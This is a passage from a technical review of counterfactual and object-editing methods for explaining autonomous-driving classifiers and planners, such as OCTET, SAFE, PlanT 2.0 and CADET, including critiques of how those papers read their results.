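The difference in predictions is statistically significant (p = 0.0028). Nobody in the control group noticed that cars on the left mattered, while 13 of the 20 people who saw the explanations mentioned it and seven didn't. Zemni and colleagues conclude that showing the right information in the image doesn't guarantee that people will notice it, and they criticise automatic benchmarks for bias detection for this reason.

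The control group saw no explanations, so the study supports using OCTET over looking at decisions alone. It doesn't show that OCTET works better than a saliency map or a series of object removals. The study also tested a flaw that OCTET is well suited to finding, since its search can move cars or add new ones.

### SAFE and the errors of saliency maps

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that a user who chooses what the search may change can miss a smaller change elsewhere. They use a saliency map to choose instead. Grad-CAM, a method that computes such a map from the classifier's gradients, gives each pixel a score s. A generator receives the image, the map and the target decision, and directly outputs an altered image x′. In training, it pays a penalty of

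‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel with a score of 1 costs nothing under this term, while changing one with a score of 0 costs the full difference.

The classifier, trained on BDD-OIA, again predicts "Move Forward" or "Stop/Slow down". SAFE reversed its decision in 93.8% of cases, compared with 56.4% and 55.1% for two similar generators that don't use the saliency map. In one "Stop" scene, SAFE faded out the vehicle ahead. In another, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light.

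Samadi and colleagues also compare SAFE with the two earlier methods, using figures they attribute to the papers on those methods.

| | Success rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 97.3% | 61.35 | 0.451 |
| OCTET | 96.1% | 54.95 | 0.422 |
| SAFE | 93.8% | 28.45 | 0.204 |

These results aren't directly comparable because SAFE used images of 128 by 256 pixels, a quarter of the size used for the other two, and explained a different type of network. The STEEX figures also differ from the 99.5% and 58.8 that Jacob and colleagues reported.

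SAFE seems to inherit some of the errors of its saliency map. If the map highlights an irrelevant patch of sky, changing the sky probably won't reverse the decision, and the engineer will see the failure when running the classifier on the result. If the map misses a region that the classifier relies on, the penalty discourages the generator from changing that region. The generator may then reverse the decision some other way, and the engineer will see a successful explanation that leaves out the important region. Zemni and colleagues cite earlier work in which some saliency maps didn't depend on the network and only traced edges in the image.

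When SAFE's changes fall on vehicles and pedestrians, that is weak evidence that the classifier relies on them, because the penalty would have pushed the changes towards the highlighted regions anyway. Samadi and colleagues nevertheless take these changes as a sign that the classifier has learned to focus on relevant features. A better test would plant a flaw in a part of the image that Grad-CAM tends to miss and check whether SAFE finds it.

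When Samadi and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 5, the average pixel change rose from 0.021 to 0.026, so their results don't clearly support their claim that a heavier penalty keeps the image closer to the original.

### Diffusion models

Since 2022, most new methods have replaced these generators with diffusion models, which turn noise into images by removing it a little at a time. To produce a counterfactual image, these methods add noise to the photograph and then remove it, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the target decision.

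The most relevant recent method for driving is *MaskDiME*, by Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026). They tested it on forward and slow-down decisions in BDD100k and BDD-OIA, on faces, and on pairs of similar-looking animals, such as cougars and cheetahs. At each step, the method finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is strongest (the top 10% for driving scenes), changes only those and their immediate neighbours, and restores the original image everywhere else. It needs no extra training and runs more than 30 times faster than DiME, the method it builds on. The paper reports results comparable to or better than the best earlier ones on all five datasets.

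Putting back the original pixels largely avoids OCTET's problem with redrawing, because most of the scene never depends on the generator. But the gradient is a kind of saliency map, so the concern about missed regions applies here too. *MaskDiME* reduces this concern by recomputing the mask at every step, so a region can become eligible for editing once the image has begun to change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) instead confines all changes to a region fixed in advance. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) chooses the region with a visual explanation method, much as SAFE does.

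Methods that change few pixels also need a different measure of realism. If 90% of each altered image is identical to the original, comparing the two sets gives a low FID even when the altered patches look wrong. The diffusion papers therefore also report a split FID, computed by altering one half of the dataset and comparing the results with the other half.

*MaskDiME* has no separate code for each object, so an engineer can't use it to move one particular car. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving a diffusion model one code per object and changing these codes during the search.

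### One change among many

A search returns only one of the changes that would reverse the decision. One remedy is to generate several different explanations. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that stops labelling a person as blond if the search either darkens the hair or adds a beard. Darkening the hair is expected to change the label, but the effect of the beard shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut. In a driving scene, an engineer can get different explanations by restricting the search to the lights, the cars and the road markings in turn.

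Running the same search several times is less informative. *MaskDiME* measures diversity as the average LPIPS distance between the results of five runs with different random seeds. Five images of the same green light with different textures could score well on this measure.

Another approach is to combine results from many images. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) collects counterfactual images for a classifier and uses language models to turn the differences into general statements about it. For a driving classifier, such a statement might be "a red light on the left leads to 'Stop'". *GIFT* then edits images to measure how much the stated feature affects the classifier's decisions. The later journal version reports that this revealed both sensible rules and unexpected biases, including on BDD driving scenes.

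The final step matters most because a language model could easily propose a plausible rule that the classifier doesn't follow. With that step, the search only has to suggest what to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) also lets a vision-language model propose edits, but uses them to test a planner's internal features.

Neither reply helps with details the generator can't draw. Zemni and colleagues found that STEEX's redrawn images sometimes lacked lane lines and brake lights. When they left out one term of the optimisation, OCTET lost some grey cars that blended into the road. If a classifier relies on a detail that disappears when the image is redrawn, no search through that generator can find it, however many images the engineer combines.

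### From classifiers to planners

These classifiers are much simpler than the planners that drive cars. Their only input is a single image, without the car's speed or route. They are trained to predict which actions a situation allows rather than which one a driver should take, so a scene in BDD-OIA can allow both stopping and moving forward. Finding that facades mislead such a classifier is weak evidence that they would mislead a planner trained on video from several cameras.

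The search doesn't require a classifier. Zemni and colleagues also used OCTET to explain a network that marks the drivable parts of the road. They replaced the decision loss with one that compares the network's output with a hand-edited map. The results suggested that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

For a planner, the decision loss could be the distance between the planned path and a path the engineer has chosen. Unlike a classifier's decision, a planned path has no obvious opposite, so the engineer would have to choose among many alternatives. The car could stop a metre earlier, stop ten metres earlier or change lane, and each target might lead to a different explanation. With several cameras and frames, the generator would also have to draw the change consistently in all of them.

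*CounterScene* (2026) looks for one change in another road user's behaviour that turns a safe scene into a dangerous one. It makes the change in a model that generates the paths of all road users, and uses no images. The search optimises for danger because the aim is to create hard closed-loop tests, so the planner's original decision may not have depended on the change it finds.

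## Altering the object list given to a planner

An object-level planner receives each road user as a row of numbers, so an engineer can delete a van without leaving a filled-in patch of image that could disturb the plan. The engineer can also move the van two metres to the left by changing one number, which is far more precise than redrawing it.

### The list and the plan

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents such a planner for the CARLA simulator. The list has one row for each vehicle within 30 m, containing six numbers: the vehicle's speed, position relative to the car (two numbers), heading, width and length. Two more rows describe the next stretches of the route. A transformer combines the rows into one vector, and a decoder turns this vector and the state of the next traffic light into four waypoints. The simulator supplies the true values for every row.

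PlanT had no rows for pedestrians or stop signs. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds both, along with static obstacles, emergency vehicles and traffic lights, and extends the range to 100 m ahead. The planner also receives the road map, the speed limit and the route, but not the car's own speed. It outputs 20 path points for steering and eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, for speed. The gap between the third and fourth waypoints sets the target speed, so a gap of 2.5 m means 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program that reads the simulator's internal state.

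The rules for what enters the list affect what an edit means. A traffic light has a row only while it is red or yellow for the car, so deleting the row amounts to turning the light green. A pedestrian has a row only while moving, so adding a stationary pedestrian gives the network an input that never occurred in training.

Deleting a row can also move the later rows up one place, so part of any change in the plan may come from the new order. PlanT 2.0 adds a vector to each row that depends on the row's place in the list, so the order of the objects can affect the plan. When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez changed only the order, the planned speed shifted by more than 2.0 m/s in 1% of cases, and the path shifted by more than 1.5 m, averaged along its length, in 1% of cases. They therefore count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the speed or the path by more than these amounts.

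### Moving a construction site

On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 out of 100, compared with 97.0 for the expert. Many of its failures happened when it had to steer around an obstacle, so Gerstenecker and colleagues edited scenes of this kind.

A construction site in CARLA consists of a warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right of the car's lane, the planned path still swerved as if the site blocked the car's lane. When they left the site in the car's lane but deleted the cones, the planner didn't react to the remaining sign. They conclude that the cones trigger a fixed reaction wherever the site is, and that the planner ignores the sign. In their view, CARLA's obstacles vary too little for the network to learn where an obstacle is in relation to the road.

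Deleting the cones shows that the sign alone isn't enough to make the car swerve, but the sign could still contribute when the cones are present. Deleting the sign and keeping the cones would test this, but the paper doesn't report that edit. It also shows only one picture of each reaction and doesn't count how often they occur.

The next test varied the distance between the car and the site. At moderate distances, the planned path went around the site. At shorter distances, the car needed to change lanes more sharply, but the path didn't turn sharply enough and ran into the site. The expert always changes lanes in nearly the same way, so Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that the network mostly memorised those paths. Deleting the site would not have revealed that the path adapts poorly to distance, because the path does depend on whether the site is there.

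The planner also sometimes grazed obstacles in ordinary runs, most often by returning to its lane too early. The expert follows its path with the same controller and doesn't do this, so the problem comes from the planned path. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the expert passes very close to obstacles, so even a small error in imitating it can cause a collision.

### Clues to what the expert will do

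In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the car's lane and oncoming traffic kept it from passing. The researchers rotated the car by different angles and recorded the target speed. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the target speed jumped to the normal driving speed, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

The expert starts to turn only when the road is clear, and the training set contains only successful drives. In the data, a turned car is therefore a reliable sign that it is safe to go, much like the dashboard brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example. The training data already included samples with the car slightly shifted and rotated, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

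Although rotating the car changes only one thing in the scene, it alters almost every number in the input, because the planner receives positions relative to the car. The jump in speed shows that the car's angle matters. Deleting the oncoming cars at each angle would test directly whether the planner stops relying on them. If it does, deleting them should change the speed at 0 degrees but not at 15.

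In another scene, a parked vehicle was about to pull out in front of the car. When the researchers moved the car closer to the parked vehicle, the planner correctly lowered the target speed until the distance was about 6 m. Below that distance, it chose 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

They trace this to the way CARLA stages the event. The arrangement of parked vehicles is unique to this scenario, so the network can recognise it and brake before anything moves. When the parked vehicle pulls out depends on the car's speed, so braking early delays it. The car then gets close to a vehicle that still hasn't pulled out, a situation absent from the training data.

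The last of these edits raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h while a pedestrian was crossing. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the network uses the limit to estimate how fast the car is going, and so plans for the longer braking distance a fast car needs. If the car were moving slowly, it might accelerate to match that plan.

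Giving the network the car's current speed, the obvious fix, made the driving worse overall in preliminary experiments. The researchers attribute this to causal confusion. A network that receives the car's speed can predict much of the expert's next action without using information about other road users.

### Retraining with other data and outputs

Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles and expert driving, and wider safety margins, but they didn't retrain the planner with any of these. Their explanations fit the results of the edits well, but without retraining we don't know how much of each flaw comes from the data.

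The researchers retrained the planner without Town13, the simulated town that contains CARLA's official validation routes. Its score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, while the expert scores 61.6. Town13 made up almost 40% of the training data, and the researchers replaced it with repeated samples from other towns. The drop could therefore come from unfamiliar roads, less varied training data, or both.

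The planner scored about the same on Bench2Drive when trained without the road map (93.3) as with it (92.4). The researchers take this as a sign that many CARLA scenarios require little awareness of the surroundings. This fits the construction test, since a planner that swerves for cones wherever they stand hardly needs a map.

Changing the output had a larger effect. A version that used waypoints for both steering and speed scored 8.1 on the validation routes, compared with 28.6 for the version with separate path points. The paper doesn't report results of the object edits for any of these retrained versions, so we can't tell from a higher score whether the shortcuts became weaker.

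*Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, can test for similar flaws in closed loop. It pairs each route that contains an unfamiliar object, layout or behaviour with a standard route at the same place. A planner that has only learned a fixed reaction to standard obstacles should do worse on the unfamiliar route.

### Deleting the road users who shouldn't matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) had earlier applied the same idea to motion forecasting, where a network predicts the paths of vehicles from a list of road users and a map. It used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to test predictions for the vehicle that recorded each scene.

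Five people labelled each scene, marking every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Their instructions were to include doubtful cases, and one person's mark was enough to keep a road user in the scene. On average, 13% of road users were marked. The researchers then deleted the rest by flagging their data as invalid at every time step. If the labels are right, the driver would have taken the same path without the deleted road users, so the recorded path is still a fair standard for judging the prediction.

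Each network predicts six possible paths. The error, minADE, is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The table shows the networks trained to predict only the recording vehicle's path.

| Network | Error before deletion | Error after deletion | Average size of the change per scene | Size of the change relative to the original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
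| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

The average error of these three networks rose by only 3 to 6%. For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes, so increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction. Their main result, a relative change of 25 to 38%, thus includes predictions that improved as well as those that got worse. The error barely changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a small number.

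They also deleted the marked road users and, in a separate test, an equal number of randomly chosen unmarked ones. Averaged over six versions of the networks, the error changed by 0.145 m when they deleted the marked road users and by 0.051 m when they deleted the unmarked ones. Deleting all the unmarked road users changed it by 0.131 m. So the marked ones had a much larger effect per road user deleted, but the unmarked ones together had almost as much effect because there were so many of them.

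One possible reason is that the networks use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though they also receive a map. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. Another possibility is that nearly empty scenes were rare in training, so the networks handle them badly. Deleting fewer road users had less effect, which fits both explanations.

Unlike Gerstenecker and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues tested several changes to the training data. For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users, randomly dropping stationary ones during training reduced the average change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and the original error from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. In a separate experiment, using the human labels to choose which road users to drop helped less, reducing the change from 0.150 m to 0.138 m. Training on all the data instead of a tenth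 of it roughly halved the change, from 0.448 m to 0.226 m.

The labels may also miss some road users that matter. In a queue of five cars, the labellers only had to mark the car directly in front. If the car at the head of the queue brakes, a good forecaster could predict that the others will soon slow down, but the benchmark would count its reliance on that car as a fault.

These numbers apply to forecasting networks from 2022 and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. The researchers released their labels so that others could repeat the test. Later work has applied object edits to planners. For example, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the effects of removing objects with PlanT 2.0's attention weights.

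### Adding one object to an empty road

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* adds objects to an empty road instead of deleting them from the full scene. If two cars each block a left turn, deleting either one leaves the turn blocked, so neither would appear to matter. The researchers used Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate planning modules. They had it plan a path with no other traffic. Then, for each object in the original scene, they had it plan again with only that object added and measured the average displacement error (ADE) between the two five-second plans.

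They argue that this isolates an object's effect because it removes every possible "confounder". But a confounder usually means a common cause that makes two things appear related, whereas at the left turn either car alone is enough to stop the manoeuvre.

In one example, a car travelling at 50 km/h plans to go straight through a junction. Adding a vehicle that will turn left from a side road makes the car slow down, which gives an ADE of 6.1 m. If the added vehicle instead stops and gives way, the ADE is 0 m. The paper presents this as an advantage over Gupta and colleagues' human labels, which would still count the stopped vehicle as important. But those labels record what a driver should watch, which can include vehicles that don't affect the current plan.

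Each score describes a road with only one object on it, so it can miss an oncoming car that matters only because an obstacle blocks the lane. Deleting that car from the full scene could reveal its effect. The paper leaves such interactions to future work, but an engineer could run both tests with about two plans per object.

Autoware also needs a predicted path for each object. This path comes from running the traffic simulation forward for ten seconds, so it can reflect the original traffic. For example, a vehicle that was slowing down for a queue would still slow down after the queue is removed.

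The researchers applied the method to 10,000 scenes at a single T-junction with no traffic lights and only vehicles on the road. They trained a small model to predict the scores, with a typical error of 0.5 m. The model takes 0.9 ms per object, while Autoware takes about 160 ms to calculate a new plan, so the model is fast enough to use while driving. However, it was trained on only one junction and one driving system.

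### Cameras, fences and impossible traffic

None of these edits tests how a planner handles pixels or perception errors. Deleting a pedestrian removes her from the list entirely, whereas a camera system might detect her late, put her in the wrong place or lose her for a few frames. When Renz and colleagues replaced the true object list with a detector's output, PlanT's driving score fell from 81.4 to 57.7. Part of the drop may have come from the detector's narrower field of view, which didn't cover vehicles behind the car.

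Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of their findings to carry over to camera-based planners in CARLA, because the causes lie mainly in the expert and the training data. This is plausible for the rotation shortcut, which any network could learn from the same drives. It is less clear for the cones, because a camera image of a construction site contains many details missing from the object list. They did not test either finding on a camera-based planner.

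An engineer also can't edit an object that isn't in the list. In one scenario, oncoming vehicles move slightly into the car's lane on a road with a fence beside it. The expert accounts for the fence, but PlanT 2.0 gets no information about it and repeatedly hits it. The researchers found this failure by letting the planner drive.

Finally, an edited list can describe traffic that would never occur. If the engineer deletes the first car in a queue, the others are waiting for no reason. She still learns something about the network from the planner's reaction, but she may learn little about how the car drives in normal traffic. She could let the simulation run for a few seconds so that the queue moves forward, but then the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the deleted car.

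## Switching off single road users inside an end-to-end planner

The agent queries inside an end-to-end planner are vectors, one for each detected road user, and together they amount to an internal object list. When an engineer blanks out a van's query, how much of the van's effect disappears depends on how the planner passes information from the cameras to the planned path.

### From camera images to a path

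*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD. It first combines the images from several cameras into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, an internal grid laid out like a map. Each agent query then collects information about one road user from this grid, and map queries do the same for lanes and crossings. An ego query represents the car itself. These queries exchange information while the network predicts how all road users will move. The final stage combines the ego query with a command such as "turn left", collects more information from the grid and outputs waypoints. UniAD then shifts the waypoints away from areas it predicts other road users will occupy.

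This final stage doesn't use the agent queries directly, so removing the van's query at this stage would change nothing. The engineer would have to remove the query before the queries exchange information, and even then the grid would still contain information about the van.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent queries a more direct role. Its ego query collects information from the agent queries and then from the map queries, and a small network turns the result into a path. Removing the van's query therefore removes the van's most direct effect on the plan. But the van can still affect the plan in other ways, because VAD supplies each road user's position separately, the other agent queries have already exchanged information with the van's query, and the map queries come from a grid computed with the van in view.

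SparseDrive (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has no BEV grid. It represents each road user by a feature vector and a box of 11 numbers for position, size, heading and velocity. It creates the ego vector by averaging features from the front camera, partly so that the plan can take account of obstacles the detector misses. A van ahead can therefore affect the ego vector without going through the van's own feature vector. *Divide and Merge* (2025) leaves out this front-camera input in its adaptation of SparseDrive, to keep information about motion and appearance separate. Removing the van in both versions could help show how much of its effect comes through the front-camera average.

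Other planners have no agent queries for the engineer to remove, or don't use them for planning. *BEVCast* (2026) describes a planner called SSR that compresses the BEV grid into 16 vectors. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), the planning stage gets its information from the grid, and an object detector is used only to improve the grid during training.

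### Zeros, averages and null tokens

Setting a vector to zero differs from deleting it. Suppose the ego query collects information from a van and a pedestrian, with raw attention scores of 2 and 1. The network converts these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing each result by their total.

| | Weight on van | Weight on pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.27 |
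| Van's vector set to zero | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Van's vector deleted | – | 1.00 |

In the simplest form of attention, a zero vector has a raw score of 0, which still gives it some weight. The ego query then gets a weaker signal about the pedestrian than it would on a street without the van.

The engineer can also replace the van's vector with a mean query, the average of many agent queries. This keeps the values closer to their usual range, but the average may still resemble a vehicle, in which case the test measures how the van's effect differs from that of a typical road user. Another option is a null token, a vector that stands for "nothing here". It works best if the planner was trained with it, because otherwise it is another unfamiliar input.

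In SparseDrive, zeroing the feature vector may leave the box in place, so the planner would still receive the van's position and speed. The network might also predict a meaningless path for the blanked-out van. SparseDrive chooses among several candidate paths and rejects any that would collide with another road user on its predicted path, so that prediction could make it reject a good candidate.

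### Comparing reliance with physics

Reliance alone doesn't show whether a planner should respond to an object. In *CADET*, Guo and colleagues therefore combine reliance with an estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car's decision, and they leave the planner's weights unchanged. *CausalVAD* (2026) also intervenes on a planner's queries, but it builds the intervention into VAD and retrains that planner.

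The first part of the score is the object's influence. If r_i is how far the plan moves when object i is removed, the influence is

I_i = r_i / (largest r in the frame)

The physics prior, written ρ_i, is

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c_i is the detector's confidence, and π_i is how much the object, or its predicted motion, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency τ_i is 1 − TTC / T_max, clipped to the range 0 to 1, where TTC is the time to collision and T_max is a fixed limit. τ_i is 0 for stationary objects outside the car's path. The class weight ω_i is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

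The score, called PCR, is I_i × (1 − ρ_i), so it is high when the planner relies on an object that seems unable to affect the car. A gate sets the score to 0 if ρ_i is at least 0.6. The method flags any object that scores above 0.5.

Suppose a frame contains a lead car and a mailbox beside the road. The inputs here are invented, with T_max set to 10 seconds.

| | Lead car | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|
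| Change in plan when removed | 4 m | 3 m |
| Influence I | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detector confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Corridor overlap | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Time to collision | 6 s, so τ = 0.4 | none, so τ = 0 |
| Class weight | 1 | 1 |
| Physics prior ρ | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| I × (1 − ρ) | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Score after the gate | 0 | 0.72 |

The planner relies on the lead car more than on the mailbox, but the method flags only the mailbox.

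Guo and colleagues say the gate guarantees that the method never flags a physically plausible object. However, ρ also depends on how confident the detector is. A pedestrian standing in the lane at night might be detected with a confidence of only 0.3. With a class weight of 1, her prior is then 0.3. If she has the largest influence in the frame, her score is 0.7, and the method flags her as an object that shouldn't matter.

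The gate also hides cases where a planner relies on a plausible object for a bad reason. For example, if a planner brakes for a lead car because of its colour rather than its distance, the car's score is still 0.

### Planted shortcuts

Real recordings don't come with labels for what a planner wrongly relies on, so Guo and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark called SpurGen. It has 400 scenes in sun, rain or darkness, containing 1,781 objects. A mock planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in or entering its path. The researchers also programmed it to brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine.

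They compared PCR with three simpler rules for flagging these shortcuts. The first flags every object with high influence, and the second every object with a low prior. The third, an invariance rule, flags influential objects of any class whose influence varies with weather and lighting.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
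| Invariance | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PCR | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone has low precision because the planner also relies on the vehicles and pedestrians it should brake for, while physics alone flags hundreds of trees that don't affect the planner. The invariance rule misses the mailboxes because they make the planner brake in all conditions, and it wrongly flags pedestrians because the planner correctly drives more cautiously around them at night.

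PCR's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence scores. Across four versions of the mock planner, F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 and was lowest for the version that relied only weakly on the shortcuts.

These results show that the score works when the shortcuts are stationary objects beside the road. The prior gives such objects low values by design, so the benchmark can't show whether physical plausibility is the right standard.

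A further test added shortcuts that look physically plausible but whose influence varies between conditions. Combining influence and physics caught only 19% of them. Adding a term for this variation raised the figure to 77%, but calculating it requires repeated measurements of the same object in different conditions, which an audit of single frames doesn't provide.

### A perfect score by construction

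After flagging objects, CADET can blank out their queries and plan again. One could check whether this makes the planner more stable by deleting every object with a low prior and measuring how far the new plan moves. A stability score of 1 means it doesn't move.

Guo and colleagues point out that this test doesn't work for the physics-only rule, which has already blanked out every object with a low prior. Deleting the same objects again can't change the plan, so the rule scores exactly 1.00 on every planner, and would even if it had blanked out objects the planner never relied on.

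They replaced this test with two others. The first deletes objects that the scene generator placed well away from the car's path, without using the prior to choose them. It still selects many of the same objects, and the physics-only rule scored 0.994. The second adds a new irrelevant object and reruns the whole procedure, including the flagging. On this insertion test, the untreated planner scored 0.822, PCR 0.969 and the physics-only rule 0.993.

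The physics-only rule is still the most stable, but it blanks out 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for PCR. In the benchmark, the planner still responded correctly to real hazards as often as before. Most of the blanked-out objects were trees that were irrelevant to driving. On a real street, the same rule would also discard parked and stopped vehicles.

### An audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then applied the method to a published version of SparseDrive, using 81 frames and 4,016 agent queries from the nuScenes driving dataset. nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, so the 81 frames cover only about 40 seconds of driving, and neighbouring frames are very similar.

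Removing a plausible road user (prior of at least 0.6) produced an average relative change of 0.046 in SparseDrive's plan, compared with 0.005 for an implausible one (prior below 0.2). So on average, SparseDrive relies much more on road users that could physically affect it.

The paper also describes the planner's spurious reliance as "occasionally severe". Its main evidence is that the most influential implausible road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as an average plausible one. But this compares a maximum with a mean. Each frame had about 40 implausible road users, and the largest of 40 values will usually be well above their average. For example, if the influence of implausible road users followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 values would average about 0.021.

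The observed value is more than twice that, so a few implausible road users may well have an unusually large effect. A better measure would be the share of implausible road users that have more influence than a typical plausible one.

Another comparison in the paper has a similar problem. The 150 flagged road users had a mean influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 plausible ones. Guo and colleagues call this difference a direct sign of causal confusion. But without the term for variation between conditions, a road user can score above 0.5 only if its influence is more than half the largest in its frame. The flagged group therefore contains only road users with high influence, while the plausible group also includes some with little or no influence.

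Dividing by the largest influence also always gives some road user an influence of 1, even if removing it barely changes the plan. With 64 plausible road users in 81 frames, at least 17 frames had none. In such a frame, the method may flag an implausible road user because nothing else had a larger effect.

SparseDrive switches to a different candidate path when the ranking changes, so a tiny edit can cause a large jump if two candidates have nearly equal scores. Blanking out detections that don't correspond to any real object would show how often this happens, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a noise floor. They cleared the planner's memory before each frame to make the frames independent, but the planner may behave differently without its memory. When Sun and colleagues removed the part that gives each road user access to its own past, the planner's average error rose from 0.61 m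 to 0.77 m.

Blanking out the flagged road users raised the stability score from 0.887 to 0.896, but this version of the score can overstate the benefit. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this small change as evidence that such errors don't show what a planner relies on, citing *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) on how strongly the car's own motion determines these errors. The distance may also have risen because some of the flagged road users provided useful information.

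The audit also can't find reliance on a real mailbox, because SparseDrive has agent queries only for the kinds of object it detects, such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones. A mailbox or a building facade could still affect the plan through the front-camera average.

### Causes of danger and evidence of danger

An object that can't endanger the car may still be evidence of a hazard. Suppose another car has stopped at a crosswalk in the next lane and blocks the view of the kerb. It is stationary and outside the corridor, so its physics prior is about 0. If it has a large influence on the plan, CADET flags it and blanks it out. But it may have stopped for a hidden pedestrian, in which case the planner should slow down.

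Suppose a car approaches the crosswalk 1,000 times with its view blocked. A pedestrian is hidden in 50 of those approaches, and the car in the next lane stops in 45 of the 50. It also stops in 45 of the other 950, perhaps to let out a passenger. When the car in the next lane has stopped, the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 45 out of 90, or 50%. If someone parked a car there on every approach, the chance would be 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

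This is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. A driver who sees the stopped car should be ten times as worried about a pedestrian, even though the car doesn't cause the danger. Guo and colleagues want to remove the influence of scene context by replacing P(Y | S) with P(Y | do(S)), where S is what the planner perceives and Y is the plan. That makes sense if the context is a quirk of how a company collected its data. But if the context includes a hidden pedestrian, the planner should use whatever it can perceive to infer that she may be there.

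CADET's physics prior would protect a car already moving into the lane, but not one driving alongside that might change lanes later. Gupta and colleagues' human labels can include the second kind of car.

An engineer could test whether a planner uses the stopped car as evidence of a hidden pedestrian by removing the car from two scenes, one where it hides the kerb and one where the planner can see that the kerb and crosswalk are empty. If it does, removing the car should have a much larger effect in the first scene. If the planner has only learned to slow down near stopped cars, the effect should be similar in both. The physics prior is about 0 in both scenes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

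### Erasing parts of the BEV grid

For planners that take information directly from the BEV grid, the engineer could try to erase the cells where the van is. There is little published work on erasing single road users this way. The closest study, *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), switches off the whole grid.

The DriveInsight planner drives in the CARLA simulator. Its planning stage receives a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid computed from cameras and a laser scanner, along with true information from the simulator, including a list of obstacles. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the planner drive. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

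| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| BEV grid | 51.66 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Road map | 94.55 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |

During training, Li and colleagues had randomly masked some inputs, so zeros were less unfamiliar to this planner than they would be to most.

They conclude that the obstacle list and the map are insignificant for the final plan. But the BEV grid also contains information about obstacles and roads, so it may have made up for the missing list or map, just as removing one of two cars that block a left turn may not change the plan because the other still blocks it. Setting the grid and the obstacle list to zero together would help test this.

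Another of their experiments shows why it matters to change inputs together. Altering only the detailed route or only the target point had little effect on where the car went. When they altered both, the car followed the new route, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

Li and colleagues also masked random parts of the grid. The car then had more collisions, ran more red lights and left the road more often, but the paper gives no numbers. Random masking shows that the planner needs the grid, but it can't show which road user the planner responds to.

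A more targeted test would replace the van's cells with cells from an empty stretch of road, or copy in a pedestrian's cells from another scene. The edit might have to cover a wider area than the van, because nearby cells can also contain information about it. Some BEV networks also carry information over from earlier frames, so the van would have to be absent from those too. As a control, the engineer could copy one patch of empty road onto another.

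### Copying activations from one run to another

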